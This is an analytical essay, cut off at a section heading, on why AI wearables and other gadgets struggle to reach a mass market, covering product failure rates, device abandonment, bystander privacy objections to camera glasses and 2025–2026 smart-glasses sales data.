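More services and better access help a device only if its owners have a reason to keep using it. People who think most failed devices met no lasting need argue that many owners never had such a reason. These owners bought the device out of curiosity, or got it as a present, and put it in a drawer once they had seen what it could do. On this view, the failure of gadgets needs no special explanation, because most new products of every kind fail.

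Alberto Savoia, an entrepreneur who worked at Google, argues that "Most new products will fail in the market, even if competently executed," as quoted in Westworth's *Four fallacies that can make your idea fail*. He calls this the Law of Market Failure. Savoia argues that the most common cause is building the wrong product, and that this is also the hardest mistake to recover from.

If a device meets no lasting need, its owners should stop using it even when it works, whereas if price is the main obstacle, people who have paid it should keep using the device.

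### How often new products fail

Estimates of the failure rate for new products vary widely. Westworth lists 95%, attributed to the business scholar Clayton Christensen; 85%, from the research firm Nielsen; and 39%, from George Castellion and Stephen Markham. In *Perspective: New Product Failure Rates* (2013), Castellion and Markham call any figure of 80% or more a myth. They write that empirical studies since 1977 have found a rate of 40% or less, and that the higher figures persist because of repetition and self-interest.

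Estimates of failure rates probably differ partly because researchers count different things. A researcher can include every idea a company considers or only products that reach the shops, and can define failure as withdrawal, a financial loss or a missed target. None of these estimates is specific to consumer electronics. Even an accurate rate would not show why products fail, since some of them may have been useful but too expensive.

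The most detailed evidence comes from cheap shop goods. Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Harbingers of Failure*, followed 8,809 new products in 111 stores of an American convenience chain, including hair mousse, children's shoelaces and sugar-free biscuits. They counted a product as a success if it was still selling three years after introduction, and 40% succeeded. All the products studied had already passed the chain's market tests, so the success rate among everything manufacturers proposed must have been lower.

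### Customers who buy flops

Anderson and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters who buys a new product first. Using loyalty-card records, they calculated what share of the new products each customer bought later failed. A customer who bought four new products, three of which the chain later dropped, would score 75%. They sorted about 29,000 customers into four groups, with scores of up to 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 67%, and over 67%.

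They then looked at more than 2,900 products that the chain introduced later and at who bought them in the first 15 weeks. Purchases by the two groups with the better records raised a product's estimated chance of surviving, while purchases by the other two groups lowered it. The researchers called the customers in these other two groups, who habitually bought products that failed, "harbingers" of failure.

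In their model, a product with no early sales has a 39.5% chance of success. With 100 early sales, that chance drops to 0.67% if half of the buyers come from the group with the worst record and the rest are spread evenly over the other customers. It rises to 71.83% if half come from the group with the best record instead.

The results were much less clear-cut when the researchers tested the model on 1,213 products they had kept aside. Guessing that every product would fail would have been right 54.1% of the time. Using total early sales raised this only to 55.0%, while using the buyers' records raised it to 61.4%. That gain is useful for a shop with limited shelf space, but it still leaves 38.6% of the predictions wrong.

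The most likely explanation is that people who often buy new products that fail have unusual tastes. They also bought more of the chain's slow-selling existing products, so a new product they like may appeal to few other people. Unlike Moore's chasm, this explanation doesn't require a breakdown in communication between groups of buyers.

The American Marketing Association's *Where Your Customers Live Can Predict Product Success* describes a 2019 study by Duncan Simester, Catherine Tucker and Clair Yang that found the same pattern in whole postcodes. In postcodes where residents bought flops at a general store, they also bought unpopular items at a clothing retailer. They gave money to political candidates who were less likely to win, and their house prices rose more slowly than those in neighbouring postcodes. The researchers followed households that moved and concluded that people with such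 tastes tend to choose the same places, more than they pick up the tastes from their neighbours.

Applying any of this to electronics is conjecture. The convenience stores' customers paid about $4 an item on average, and they could try an odd new drink without much thought. People think more carefully before buying a $699 pin, and its maker can improve it after launch. Some buyers of the AI Pin may well have owned a 3D television and Google Glass too, but researchers would need their purchase histories to find out whether they were harbingers.

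### Why continued use tells more than a sale

An advertisement, a discount or a good position on the shelf can produce a first purchase. A repeat buyer knows the product and still prefers it to the alternatives, so a second purchase is better evidence of the buyer's tastes. Repeat purchases were also more informative among flop-buyers. When flop-buyers' share of a product's early sales rose from 25% to 50%, its chance of success fell by about 31%. When the researchers counted only customers who had bought flops at least three times each, it fell by 56%.

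People rarely buy the same gadget twice, so the closest equivalent to a repeat purchase is continued use. Suppose that every quarter a company sells a device to 100,000 new users and 40% of existing users stop using it.

| Quarter | Units sold so far | Active users | Active users as a share of units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 80% |
| 4 | 400,000 | 218,000 | 54% |
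| 8 | 800,000 | 246,000 | 31% |
| 16 | 1,600,000 | 250,000 | 16% |

If a company sells 100,000 devices a quarter and 40% of users stop each quarter, the number of active users levels off at about 250,000. At that point, 100,000 people stop each quarter and new buyers only replace them. The ceiling is quarterly sales divided by the share of users who stop each quarter. Doubling sales would raise it to 500,000, while cutting the share who stop to 10% would raise it to a million. The company could announce its millionth sale in the tenth quarter even though the number of users had hardly changed for a year.

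Real owners stop using a device at different rates. Some may find a lasting use for it, as many smart-speaker owners did with music and timers, while the rest stop within months. If 30% of each quarter's 100,000 buyers stay for good, the company gains 30,000 lasting users a quarter for as long as sales hold up. The number of lasting users therefore depends heavily on whether abandonment slows after the first few months.

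### How long people wear trackers

Fitness trackers provide the best data on abandonment because they log their own use. Hermsen, Moons and colleagues (2017), in *Determinants for Sustained Use of an Activity Tracker*, studied 711 people in four French cities who had received a Fitbit Zip, a step counter that clips onto clothing. After 100 days 73.9% were still using it, but after 320 days only 16.0% were. The steady loss of 40% a quarter in the invented example would leave a similar share after 320 days, about 17%, but in the French study abandonment sped up after the first 100 days.

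The trackers were free, so the purchase price can't explain why people stopped using them, but lack of need is not the only other explanation. The main reasons people gave were flat batteries, faults and losing the tracker, which about a fifth of those who answered the last questionnaire mentioned. Someone who valued the tracker would presumably have replaced a battery, but a broken or lost tracker is weaker evidence that its owner didn't need it. People may also care less about a free device than about one they chose and paid for.

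Two other studies found a similar decline. In *Assessing the Influence of a Fitbit Physical Activity Monitor*, 20 of 30 trainee doctors still used their trackers after one month and 10 after six. At one month, half the group said they forgot to charge the tracker or put it on. *Fitbit Use and Activity Levels From Intervention to 2 Years After* reports that average adherence to wearing the device was 85% during a 12-week exercise programme and about 40% over the next two years. In a comparison group with a lighter programme, adherence fell from 60% to 30%. So a fair amount of use continued long after the novelty must have worn off.

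Surveys of owners give lower rates of abandonment. The research firm Gartner (2016) surveyed 9,592 people in Australia, Britain and the United States, and found that 30% of fitness trackers and 29% of smartwatches were no longer used. Owners who had stopped said they did not find the device useful, got bored with it or stopped when it broke. Paré, Leaver and Bourget (2018), in *Diffusion of the Digital Health Self-Tracking Movement in Canada*, found that 259 of 1,014 owners of health-tracking devices, or 25.5%, had stopped using them.

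These rates are probably lower because a survey reaches many owners in their first few months, when most people are still using a new device. Someone who threw a tracker away years ago may not mention it. The surveys also cover people who bought their devices, unlike the French study.

The Canadian answers support the no-need view better on why people stopped using the device than on why they acquired it. Of the people who had stopped, 42.9% had lost interest, but only 14.7% said they had acquired the device out of curiosity, so most apparently expected to use it.

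### The Rabbit R1 and AI recorders

Makers of AI wearables publish very little about continued use. Rabbit's Jesse Lyu gave one of the few available figures when he told The Verge in October 2024 that about 20,000 people were using the R1 each day, a fifth of the number sold.

Even that figure may be too high, since it fits his count of 5,000 simultaneous users only if each daily user spent six hours a day with the device. The number of daily users reached 34,000 on the day Rabbit released a major software feature, which means many owners still had their R1 nearby and would pick it up to try something new. Evidently, people can return to a device out of curiosity as well as buy it for that reason.

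AI note-taking recorders seem to have found a more lasting use. Plaud, the best-known maker, sells small recorders that attach to a phone or to clothing, with software that transcribes and summarises conversations. *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Plaud had two million users in June 2026 and projected sales of $500 million for the year. By October the cumulative total had passed three million, according to CoRRiENTE's *AI音声デバイス「Plaud」世界累計ユーザー数が300万人を突破* (2026), though this may include people who have stopped using the recorders.

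Plaud's subscription revenue is better evidence. Nicolas (2026), in *Plaud*, reports the company's claim that annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in two years, and 钛媒体's *Plaud软件年化收入破1亿美元，硬件明星开始软件叙事* identifies this as software revenue. With two million users, that is about $50 a year per user, from a service they can cancel. But owners can lose interest months before a yearly subscription ends, and a fast-growing company can add new subscribers faster than it loses old ones. The figures show strong demand, but we would need renewal rates to know how long people stay.

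People who spend their days in meetings needed notes long before AI could write them, so a recorder has an obvious use. That need is strongest at work, and Plaud has been selling more to companies in Japan. A device can meet a lasting need and still be a niche product if most households don't share that need. Plaud has also started putting its recorder into a more familiar product, earbuds (Bonifacic, 2026, *Plaud made earbuds for people who want to record every meeting*).

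### The smartwatch

The smartwatch shows that a vague initial purpose is a poor reason to dismiss a device. Apple introduced its watch in September 2014 as a timepiece, a new way to keep in touch and a fitness aid. Wearers could send each other taps and their heartbeats, and the gold version started at $10,000.

Two years later, only 10% of the people in Gartner's survey used a smartwatch. The abandonment rate was 29%, hardly changed since 2013 even though the watches had improved. This surprised Gartner analyst Angela McIntyre, according to TechCentral.ie (2016). Someone who held the no-need view could reasonably have predicted that smartwatches would fade.

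Health and fitness became the Apple Watch's main purpose. Apple dropped the gold watch in 2016 and added GPS for runners and water resistance for swimmers. In 2018 it added fall detection and an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. By 2019, about one in five American adults regularly wore a smartwatch or fitness tracker, according to the Pew Research Center.

*Changing User Experience of Wearable Activity Monitors Over 7 Years* (Beckett, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 237 people in 2016 and 475 in 2023, all current or former users of an activity tracker or smartwatch. Apple's share of the devices rose from 3% to 44%. Current users had worn theirs for a median of 18 months in 2023, up from 7 months in 2016. The most common motive in 2023 was improving health, which half of the respondents chose.

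The comparison is rough. The first group was Australian and mostly female, while the second was mostly American and male. People could also have owned a device for longer by 2023 simply because the devices had been around for longer. Both groups were volunteers, so the surveys can't show what share of all owners gave up.

Former users in 2016 tended to say they had stopped because they had learned everything they could from the device, whereas in 2023 they were more often dissatisfied with it. A need can be real but short-lived, and someone who knows how far they walk on a normal day may not need to keep counting. The share of current users who found step counts useful fell from 95% to 66%, while 71% found heart-rate readings useful in 2023. Heart rate changes with exercise, illness and sleep, so there is more reason to keep checking it.

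### Testing for a need before launch

A defender of the no-need view can reply that the first smartwatches met no lasting need and the later ones did. That may be right, but the view can easily fit any outcome if people judge whether a device met a need by whether it succeeded. If the AI Pin had sold in the millions, people could have said just as confidently that everyone had been longing to put down their phone.

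A claim about whether a device meets a lasting need is testable only if it is made before the sales figures are known. Someone who believes in a device should say who will use it, for what and how often, and what result would prove them wrong. Gartner partly did this in 2016, when it advised makers to sell smartwatches on health tracking and the convenience of getting alerts on the wrist, but it did not predict how many people would still be wearing one a year later.

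Makers of packaged goods have run tests of this kind for decades. Anderson and colleagues describe ASSESSOR, a method that Alvin Silk and Glen Urban published in 1978. People see advertisements for a new product, can buy it in a mock shop, and can later order more by post. The first purchases help predict how many people will try the product, and the postal orders help predict how many will buy it again. Such tests miss many failures. In *Harbingers of Failure*, 60% of the products disappeared within three years even though they had passed the chain's tests. One reason may be that testers have unusual tastes, so a company should choose them at random rather than rely on volunteers.

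A company could lend working AI devices to a random sample of households and give a second sample the same assistant as a phone app. Before starting, it would set a threshold, such as 30% of the first group still using the device weekly at the end of the trial. When the trial ended, it would ask for the devices back or let people buy them at the planned price.

The results would help separate the no-need view from other explanations. If both groups lost interest, there was probably no lasting need. If the app group used the assistant as much as the device group, the need was real but the phone already met it. If people used the device constantly but gave it back when asked to pay, the price was too high. The test should last about a year, because a three-month trial of the French trackers would have looked like a success.

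Jeff Hawkins used a cheaper test before building the Palm Pilot. He carried a block of wood in his shirt pocket and pretended to look up appointments on it, to see when he would reach for such a device. This was a good way to find out what the Pilot should do, but it tested the needs of only one very motivated person.

No trial can measure demand for features that don't exist yet. Apple's first watch might well have failed a year-long test in 2015, three years before Apple released a watch that could record an electrocardiogram. That result would have counted against the 2015 watch, but Apple could still have argued that a later model would do better, provided it said what the new model would do and ran the test again.

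## The view that bystanders and social norms keep devices off the mass market

A year-long trial would show what a device is worth to its owners, but not how it affects the people around them. Someone who wears camera glasses to a café gets the photographs, while everyone else there risks being in them without agreeing to it. On this view, people resent that and blame the wearer, so only the few owners who don't mind being unpopular keep using the device.

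Economists call harm to people outside a sale an externality. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, says in CIVICUS's *Smart glasses are covert recording devices* (2026) that phones cause less of this harm because people can see someone filming with one and can object, leave or behave differently. Glasses look much the same whether or not they are recording, and so does a pendant with an always-on microphone.

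The externality affects the wearer only when other people react. Suppose camera glasses are worth $30 a month to their owner, and each awkward moment, such as a hostile stare or a request to take them off, feels like losing $2. A programmer whose friends all own similar gadgets has five such moments a month and is still $20 better off, so the programmer keeps wearing them. A teacher who wears the glasses around pupils and parents has 25 and is $20 worse off, so the teacher will stop wearing them despite liking them as much as the programmer does.

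The problem could also get worse as the product spreads. In the Bass model, each new owner makes other people more likely to buy. If most people first notice the glasses when a stranger films them, early owners will put others off instead.

### Google Glass

Google unveiled Glass in April 2012 and began delivering it to American testers a year later, for $1,500. It was a thin metal frame with a small prism above the right eye, which showed messages, directions and search results. The wearer could take photographs or video with a tap or a spoken command. Google opened sales to the American public in May 2014, and Glass reached Britain in June at £1,000.

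A bar in Seattle announced a ban on Google Glass in March 2013, before the first testers had received theirs. *Meta's Ray-Bans are being banned from pubs, restaurants, and theatres* (Cluley, 2026) recalls that restaurants turned wearers away and people called them "glassholes". British cinemas' trade association advised its members to keep such devices out of auditoriums. Its chief executive, Phil Clapp, said at the time that it was hard to tell when they were recording, according to *Meta smart glasses* (Constantin, 2026). Google barred face-recognition apps from Glass in 2013 and later published advice to testers on how not to be rude. It stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015.

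Glass, which people often cite as proof that social norms can kill a product, had other serious problems. It cost more than twice as much as a new iPhone and did much less, and recording video quickly drained the battery. In November 2014, Reuters found that nine of the 16 Glass app developers it contacted had given up, mostly because of the device's limits or a lack of customers. Google sold Glass as an unfinished product for testers, so nobody knows how a finished one would have sold at $300.

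There is some direct evidence of disapproval. In a 2014 survey by the research firm Toluna, 72% of Americans gave privacy as a reason not to wear Glass, though few of them would have paid $1,500 for it even without that concern. Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 31 people in cafés where a researcher was wearing a mock-up of similar glasses, and most were indifferent or negative. Indifference was common enough that a typical wearer could probably have gone most days without an argument.

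In 2017 Google announced a workplace version of Glass for settings such as factories and warehouses. The farm-machinery maker AGCO used it to show assembly instructions to workers who had their hands full. Their colleagues knew what the glasses were for, and the employer set the rules. But hands-free instructions were also more useful to these workers than messages were to most consumers, so we can't tell how much of the difference between workplace and consumer adoption was social. Google stopped selling the workplace version in 2023, so acceptance by colleagues evidently wasn't enough to keep it on the market.

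Meta's Ray-Ban glasses did far better with the public, selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me*). They look like ordinary Ray-Bans and cost a fraction of what Glass did. The earlier Ray-Ban Stories looked just as ordinary but sold much worse, so familiar frames are not enough by themselves.

Camera glasses with ordinary frames attract much less hostility than Google Glass did, mainly because other people don't notice the camera. The harm to bystanders is no smaller, and it is harder for them to object.

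### What bystanders and wearers think

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 525 people in China about recording with camera glasses in six situations, including a street, a gym and a hospital. Of these, 232 answered as wearers, though most were potential rather than actual users, and 293 answered as bystanders. On a seven-point scale, bystanders' concern about privacy averaged 5.07, while wearers' concern about affecting others averaged 4.59. On average, wearers thought recording was reasonable in every situation, even among strangers at a gym.

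Bystanders could choose several answers when asked how they would react.

| Reaction | Share of bystanders, lowest to highest situation |
|---|---|
| Avoid the camera | 52–80% |
| Show disapproval without speaking | 31–51% |
| Ask the wearer to stop | 26–51% |
| Ask the wearer to delete the recording | 31–39% |
| Complain to someone in authority | 0–13% |
| Accept it | 10–15%, but 35% in a professional setting |

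These are predictions about imagined situations, and people may be less bold in a real gym than they are in a survey. The researchers had shown everyone pictures of the glasses and explained the recording light, but real bystanders might not notice either. More than 80% of the participants had a degree. Wearers and bystanders also agreed on more than the paper's title suggests. They differed clearly overall on only two of ten kinds of information and protection: limits on sharing the recording and asking permission first.

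In the survey, wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned about other people's privacy, but bystanders were about equally concerned however well they knew the glasses. If disapproval were mainly a reaction to novelty, it should have been weaker among bystanders who knew the product. However, the survey compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they got used to the glasses. The wearers who knew the glasses better may have been less concerned to begin with.

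Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the small light that shows when the glasses are recording was sufficient. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of users' YouTube videos, reports that the light on Meta's glasses was hard to see by day and that many bystanders didn't know what it meant. One wearer, whose fiancée disliked having her picture taken with a phone, praised "how sneaky" the glasses were because she didn't notice them.

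Other work suggests that people's views depend on the wearer's purpose. In a 2016 experiment by Halley Profita and colleagues, 1,200 people judged someone's use of a head-worn display in public more acceptable when they knew it was helping a person with a disability. Bruna (2026), in *The connected gaze*, interviewed 7 users of smart glasses and 15 non-users, and found that descriptions of the surroundings were particularly useful to people with impaired sight. But users also valued the glasses for filming from their own point of view and for gathering evidence against others. Bruna describes non-users as caught between "resistance and regret".

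Reactions to recording pendants and similar wearables are mixed in much the same way. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,053 social-media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that decides when to record and turns the clips into a searchable diary. Some commenters compared it to dystopian fiction and asked whether recording people without consent was legal. Others thought it could help people with dementia, or wanted to use it to win arguments with a partner who denied having said something. Some found it too expensive. The researchers did not report how common each opinion was, and people who comment on a gadget are not a representative sample of the public.

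### Recording signals and face recognition

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warned in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026) that people may change how they behave in public just because someone nearby might be secretly recording. A wearer who films friends for private use is exempt from the EU's main privacy rules, but loses that exemption by posting the video on a public account. Makers have their own duties and cannot leave it to wearers to inform bystanders.

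The EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, called for recording to be made obvious through bright lights, sounds, messages to nearby phones or "unique designs". Recording should also stop at once if someone covers the light, according to 何's *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (2026). The statement is guidance with no legal force, according to B.T.'s *EU-råd vil gøre smartbrillers optagelser mere tydelige* (2026).

A clear signal would shift some of the burden back to the wearer, because people who know they are being filmed can object. A distinctive design would go further by removing the ordinary look that has helped Meta's glasses sell. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the signal modest, but they also have a reason to improve it, since people who trusted the light would not need to suspect every wearer. Meta announced in July 2026 that its glasses would stop recording when they detected a covered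 light. Kashif (2026) reports in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* that the company was updating older models to make the light harder to hide.

A recording light does little to protect people from face recognition. Collins describes how two Harvard students in 2024 used Meta's glasses, a face-search engine and public databases to identify strangers and find their home addresses. The same method works with a phone photo, but pointing a phone at a stranger's face is much more conspicuous. In April 2026, 75 civil liberties groups urged Meta to drop its plans to add face recognition to the glasses, according to EPIC's *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (2026).

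Bystanders also have to worry about what the company does with the recordings. The Irish Times (2026) reports that workers at a Kenyan contractor, who labelled footage from Meta's glasses to train AI, alleged they had seen people having sex and using the toilet. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU governments are backing changes to privacy law that could make such training easier. Five of those governments, including France and Germany, have also called for a common EU position on the glasses, citing the risks to bystanders.

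Other governments disagree about how strict to be. Norway's government plans to ask parliament for a temporary ban in certain public places. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against recording with smart glasses in places such as changing rooms because he thought its definition of a recording device was too broad. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner (2026) advises wearers to tell people they are recording rather than rely on the light, although the country's privacy law generally exempts personal use.

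### Bans by venues

Venues can restrict devices without waiting for legislators. By August 2026, American school districts, the US immigration agency ICE and some basketball arenas had restricted Meta's glasses, Constantin reports. Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) also lists the courts of England and Wales. The London restaurateur Jeremy King told The Guardian he was banning the glasses too, according to PetaPixel's *UK Venues Ban Meta Smart Glasses En Masse* (2026).

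Some reports exaggerated the backlash. Several outlets said the Wetherspoon pub chain had banned the glasses, but the company said it had only applied its existing rule against covert filming, which also covers phones (Carey, 2026, *UK Pub Chain Clarifies Smart Glasses ‘Ban’ Reports*). The UK Cinema Association said many operators were restricting camera glasses, but it knew of no member that had banned them outright. It gave piracy as one of two reasons for the restrictions, so not every restriction is meant to protect bystanders.

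Even a limited number of bans could matter a lot, because people want to wear glasses all day. Philadelphia's courts let visitors bring in a phone that is switched off and put away, but they ban smart glasses entirely, even with prescription lenses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A visitor who needs glasses would have to carry a second pair. Most people rarely go to court, but a teacher at a school with a ban would need the second pair every working day. Such bans would reduce active use before they affected sales, and most of them came after the 7 million sales of 2025.

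Enthusiasts are not always more tolerant, either. DEF CON, a large hacker conference, banned smart glasses in 2026 and told people with prescription pairs to bring other eyewear, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Hackers know better than most people what a hidden camera can do. The programmer in the earlier example may meet objections from friends who worry about security, even if friends who like gadgets don't mind.

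### The Friend pendant

Friend is a companion device worn as a pendant. It listens to its wearer's day through a microphone and sends comments to the wearer's phone. It cost $129 in 2025. That autumn, its founder, Avi Schiffmann, spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, including about 11,000 cards inside trains. The posters were mostly white space, and people soon wrote on many of them, urging readers to make real friends or calling the pendant a surveillance device. Schiffmann said he had expected this and welcomed the attention.

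The graffiti shows that some New Yorkers strongly disliked the idea, but not how many, since a few hundred people with pens could have defaced many posters. It also doesn't show that disapproval held back sales. The campaign made a little-known product famous, and many people who saw it would never have wanted an artificial companion.

Much of the criticism was about what the pendant implied about its wearer, not about being recorded. *If I Can See You* (2026), an interview study of people in close relationships with AI companions, describes their fears about giving the companion a body that others could see. One worried about becoming "a target", and another expected people to ask why he wasn't talking to a real friend. A pendant worn on the chest invites this kind of judgment more than a private chat on a phone does, and a brighter recording light would only make the pendant more noticeable.

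### Glasses without a camera

In September 2026 Meta announced Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera (Campbell, 2026, *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera*). They play music, handle calls and give access to Meta's AI assistant. They start at $349 (TechSpot, 2026, *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras*), only $30 less than the 2025 camera model cost at launch.

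Commentators took the new model as an answer to the backlash, but according to Atallah (2026), in *Will Ray-Ban Meta's new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?*, Meta said the glasses focused on the feature people used most. Both explanations could be true. If owners mainly listen to music and make calls, the camera exposes them to disapproval for a function that many of them seldom need.

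Removing the camera solves only part of the problem. The glasses still have microphones, and the EDPB warned that advanced microphones in smart glasses can pick up conversations the wearer isn't part of. Bystanders may also fail to tell the two models apart and treat owners of the audio version with some of the same suspicion as camera wearers. Without a camera, the assistant also can't read a sign or describe a room, so people with impaired sight would lose one of its most valuable uses.

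### Why some norms relax and others harden

Defenders of AI wearables point out that people have disapproved of popular devices before. When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, it included a second headphone socket and a button for talking over the music, because its chairman, Akio Morita, thought listening alone would seem rude. People mocked Apple's AirPods in 2016 for looking like the heads of electric toothbrushes. Both objections faded quickly, but neither device affected bystanders much beyond making it easier for the wearer to ignore them.

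Camera phones are a closer comparison. In the early 2000s, gyms and swimming pools banned them, and Samsung, which made them, restricted them in its own factories. South Korea's phone makers agreed to add a shutter sound that users could not silence. In 2004, the United States outlawed secretly photographing people's bodies on federal property. Most people came to accept camera phones in the street, while rules against using them in changing rooms remained. The public got used to the cameras but also gained some protection from their worst uses.

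Acceptance has even declined in some places. London On The Inside's *Hold the Phone(s)* describes nightclubs that ban photography, including Fabric in London, which banned someone for life for filming another clubber and mocking them online. Smoking shows that social norms can turn against a product after it has reached the mass market. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and smoking indoors was normal, but tolerance fell as evidence grew that smoke harmed other people.

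These cases suggest that disapproval fades when people object only because a device is unfamiliar, or when they can see how it is being used and stop the worst abuses. It tends to last when the harm is real and bystanders can't protect themselves. Camera glasses with weak recording signals fit the second description better, and would fit it even more closely with face recognition. OpenAI is reportedly developing a home speaker with a camera, which would be easier for guests to see and ask about.

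How many people own a device probably also affects whether others accept it. Nearly everyone who risked being photographed by a camera phone soon had one, so people put up with other people's cameras and enjoyed their own. If only one adult in ten owns camera glasses, the other nine risk being photographed and get little in return. The norm might therefore relax if many more people owned the glasses, but it might also stop that from happening. Written rules can outlast the product that prompted them. British cinemas' trade association wrote its policy for Google Glass in 2014, and it was still on the association's website when Meta's glasses became popular.

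## Do strong early sales predict a mass market? The case of AI glasses

AI glasses are the first AI wearables to sell in the millions. All six explanations for why devices stay niche can account for an AI pin that hardly anyone bought, but they lead to different forecasts for a product that sells well at first.

| If the main obstacle is | After strong early sales, expect |
|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers wanting a different product | Growth until the enthusiasts have bought, then a stall unless the product changes |
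| Price | Continued growth for as long as prices fall |
| The phone | Continued growth only if the product does something better than a phone |
| Too few services and other users | Faster growth, because more owners attract more services |
| No lasting need | Good sales for a year or two, with falling use and few second purchases |
| Bystanders and social norms | Slower growth as more people encounter the product, especially where rules are strict |

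A year or two of rising sales is consistent with almost every row of the table, because enthusiasts buy first and owners take time to lose interest. To tell the explanations apart, we need to know how sales change after the initial surge and whether owners keep using what they bought.

### From Ray-Ban Stories to 7 million pairs

Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban, released the Ray-Ban Stories camera glasses in September 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that the companies had sold about 300,000 pairs by February 2023, but that about 27,000 people, fewer than one in ten buyers, were using them each month.

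The Ray-Ban Meta glasses followed in October 2023. EssilorLuxottica said in February 2025 that it had sold 2 million pairs since their launch. It sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025 alone, including Oakley models, according to its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026). The research firm Omdia estimated in *Global AI glasses shipments reach 8.7 million units* (2026) that all companies together shipped 8.7 million pairs that year, 7.4 million of them Meta's.

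Part of that growth came from new countries, including India, Mexico and Brazil. Each new country adds its own early buyers, so worldwide sales can climb steeply even if they are levelling off in older markets. Worldwide sales are therefore a poor guide to how widely the glasses have spread in any one country.

IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) attributes much of Meta's lead to EssilorLuxottica's retail network, which puts the glasses in opticians' shops next to ordinary frames. Someone who goes to an optician for new glasses already plans to wear them all day. The AI version is an upgrade to something they need anyway, which makes it much easier to sell than an AI pin.

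In 2026 Meta and EssilorLuxottica added styles designed for prescription lenses in April, from $499, and a Meta-branded collection in June, from $299. EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026) describes the June collection as aimed at "broader audiences". No other maker came close to Meta's volume. The largest rivals were mostly Chinese companies such as Xiaomi, RayNeo and Rokid, and Meta does not sell directly in mainland China.

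### Two counts of the same six months

Sales kept growing in the first half of 2026, but research firms disagree widely about how fast. In *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026), Omdia counted 4.2 million AI glasses, up 127% on a year earlier. Counterpoint put the growth at 263%. Horne (2026) reports in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* that Counterpoint found that 96% of the glasses had no display and that Meta made 94% of those.

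EconoTimes' *Meta Captures 94% of No-Display AI Glasses Shipments in First Half* (2026) explains that the two firms define the category differently. Counterpoint includes glasses that combine AI with an augmented-reality display, but these hardly affect the growth rate. Shipments of glasses without a display rose by 258%, almost the same rate as total shipments.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Ecosystem & Market Trends H1 2026 Update* (2026) describes a second, wider category, smart glasses, which is a better clue.

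| First half of 2026 | Growth on the year | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia, AI glasses | 127% | 81% |
| Counterpoint, smart glasses | 212% | about 84% |
| Counterpoint, AI glasses | 263% | about 92% |

The 92% combines Meta's shares of glasses with and without displays. Meta's share of Counterpoint's wider category is nearly the same as its share in Omdia's data, so the two probably cover a similar range of products. Yet the growth rates differ by 85 percentage points. Different definitions therefore seem to explain less than half of the gap. The rest must come from different estimates of how many pairs companies shipped.

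EssilorLuxottica's accounts fit the lower estimate better. The company reported that its revenue from AI glasses almost doubled in the second quarter. Counterpoint estimated that sales of display-less glasses grew by 210% in the first quarter, according to ICTbusiness' *Intelligent Eyewear Market Grew 83 Percent in 1Q26*, so they must have grown by more than 258% in the second for the half-year to match the higher estimate. If unit sales rose that much while revenue less than doubled, revenue per pair must have fallen by over 40%. The $299 collection probably explains little of such a fall, because it arrived only a week before the quarter ended. A big shift in sales from EssilorLuxottica's shops to Meta's own website could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

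Omdia's figures are also hard to reconcile. A rise of 127% to 4.2 million pairs in the first half of 2026 implies about 1.85 million in the first half of 2025. If the total for 2025 was 8.7 million, about 6.9 million pairs shipped in the second half, and shipments then fell 39% in the first half of 2026. Some drop is normal after holiday shopping, but Counterpoint reported a 22% rise in display-less glasses between the same two half-years. Omdia also called 4.2 million a record, so it may have meant a record for a first half, or it may have lowered its estimate for 2025.

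The safest conclusion is that sales at least roughly doubled. The company's revenue provides a more exact figure, but it covers only one seller.

### The slowdown in the third quarter

In April 2026, EssilorLuxottica said in *Q1 2026 Revenue* (2026) that AI glasses had supported its growth in North America and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In July, it described their growth as "exponential". In October, it reported in *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) that "wearables" had grown 20% in the third quarter, after adjusting for exchange rates. Its traditional business grew by more than 6%.

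KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters story from 21 October, reports that sales of the Meta glasses had slowed from earlier in the year. Investors were still relieved because the ordinary eyewear business had done well. The shares had nearly halved in the year since their peak, but rose more than 14% that day.

The 20% growth in wearables isn't directly comparable with the near-doubling in the spring, because wearables include Nuance Audio, glasses with built-in hearing assistance for people with mild to moderate hearing loss. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) gives wearables revenue as €486 million, up from €402 million, with no separate figure for AI glasses. If, for example, the hearing glasses brought in €20 million of the €402 million and €50 million of the €486 million,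 AI glasses would have grown by only 14%.

Unit sales could also have grown faster than revenue. If the cheaper models cut average revenue per pair by 10%, a 20% rise in revenue would mean a third more pairs sold. Growth still slowed, because neither adjustment would bring it close to the spring's rate.

### What could have caused it

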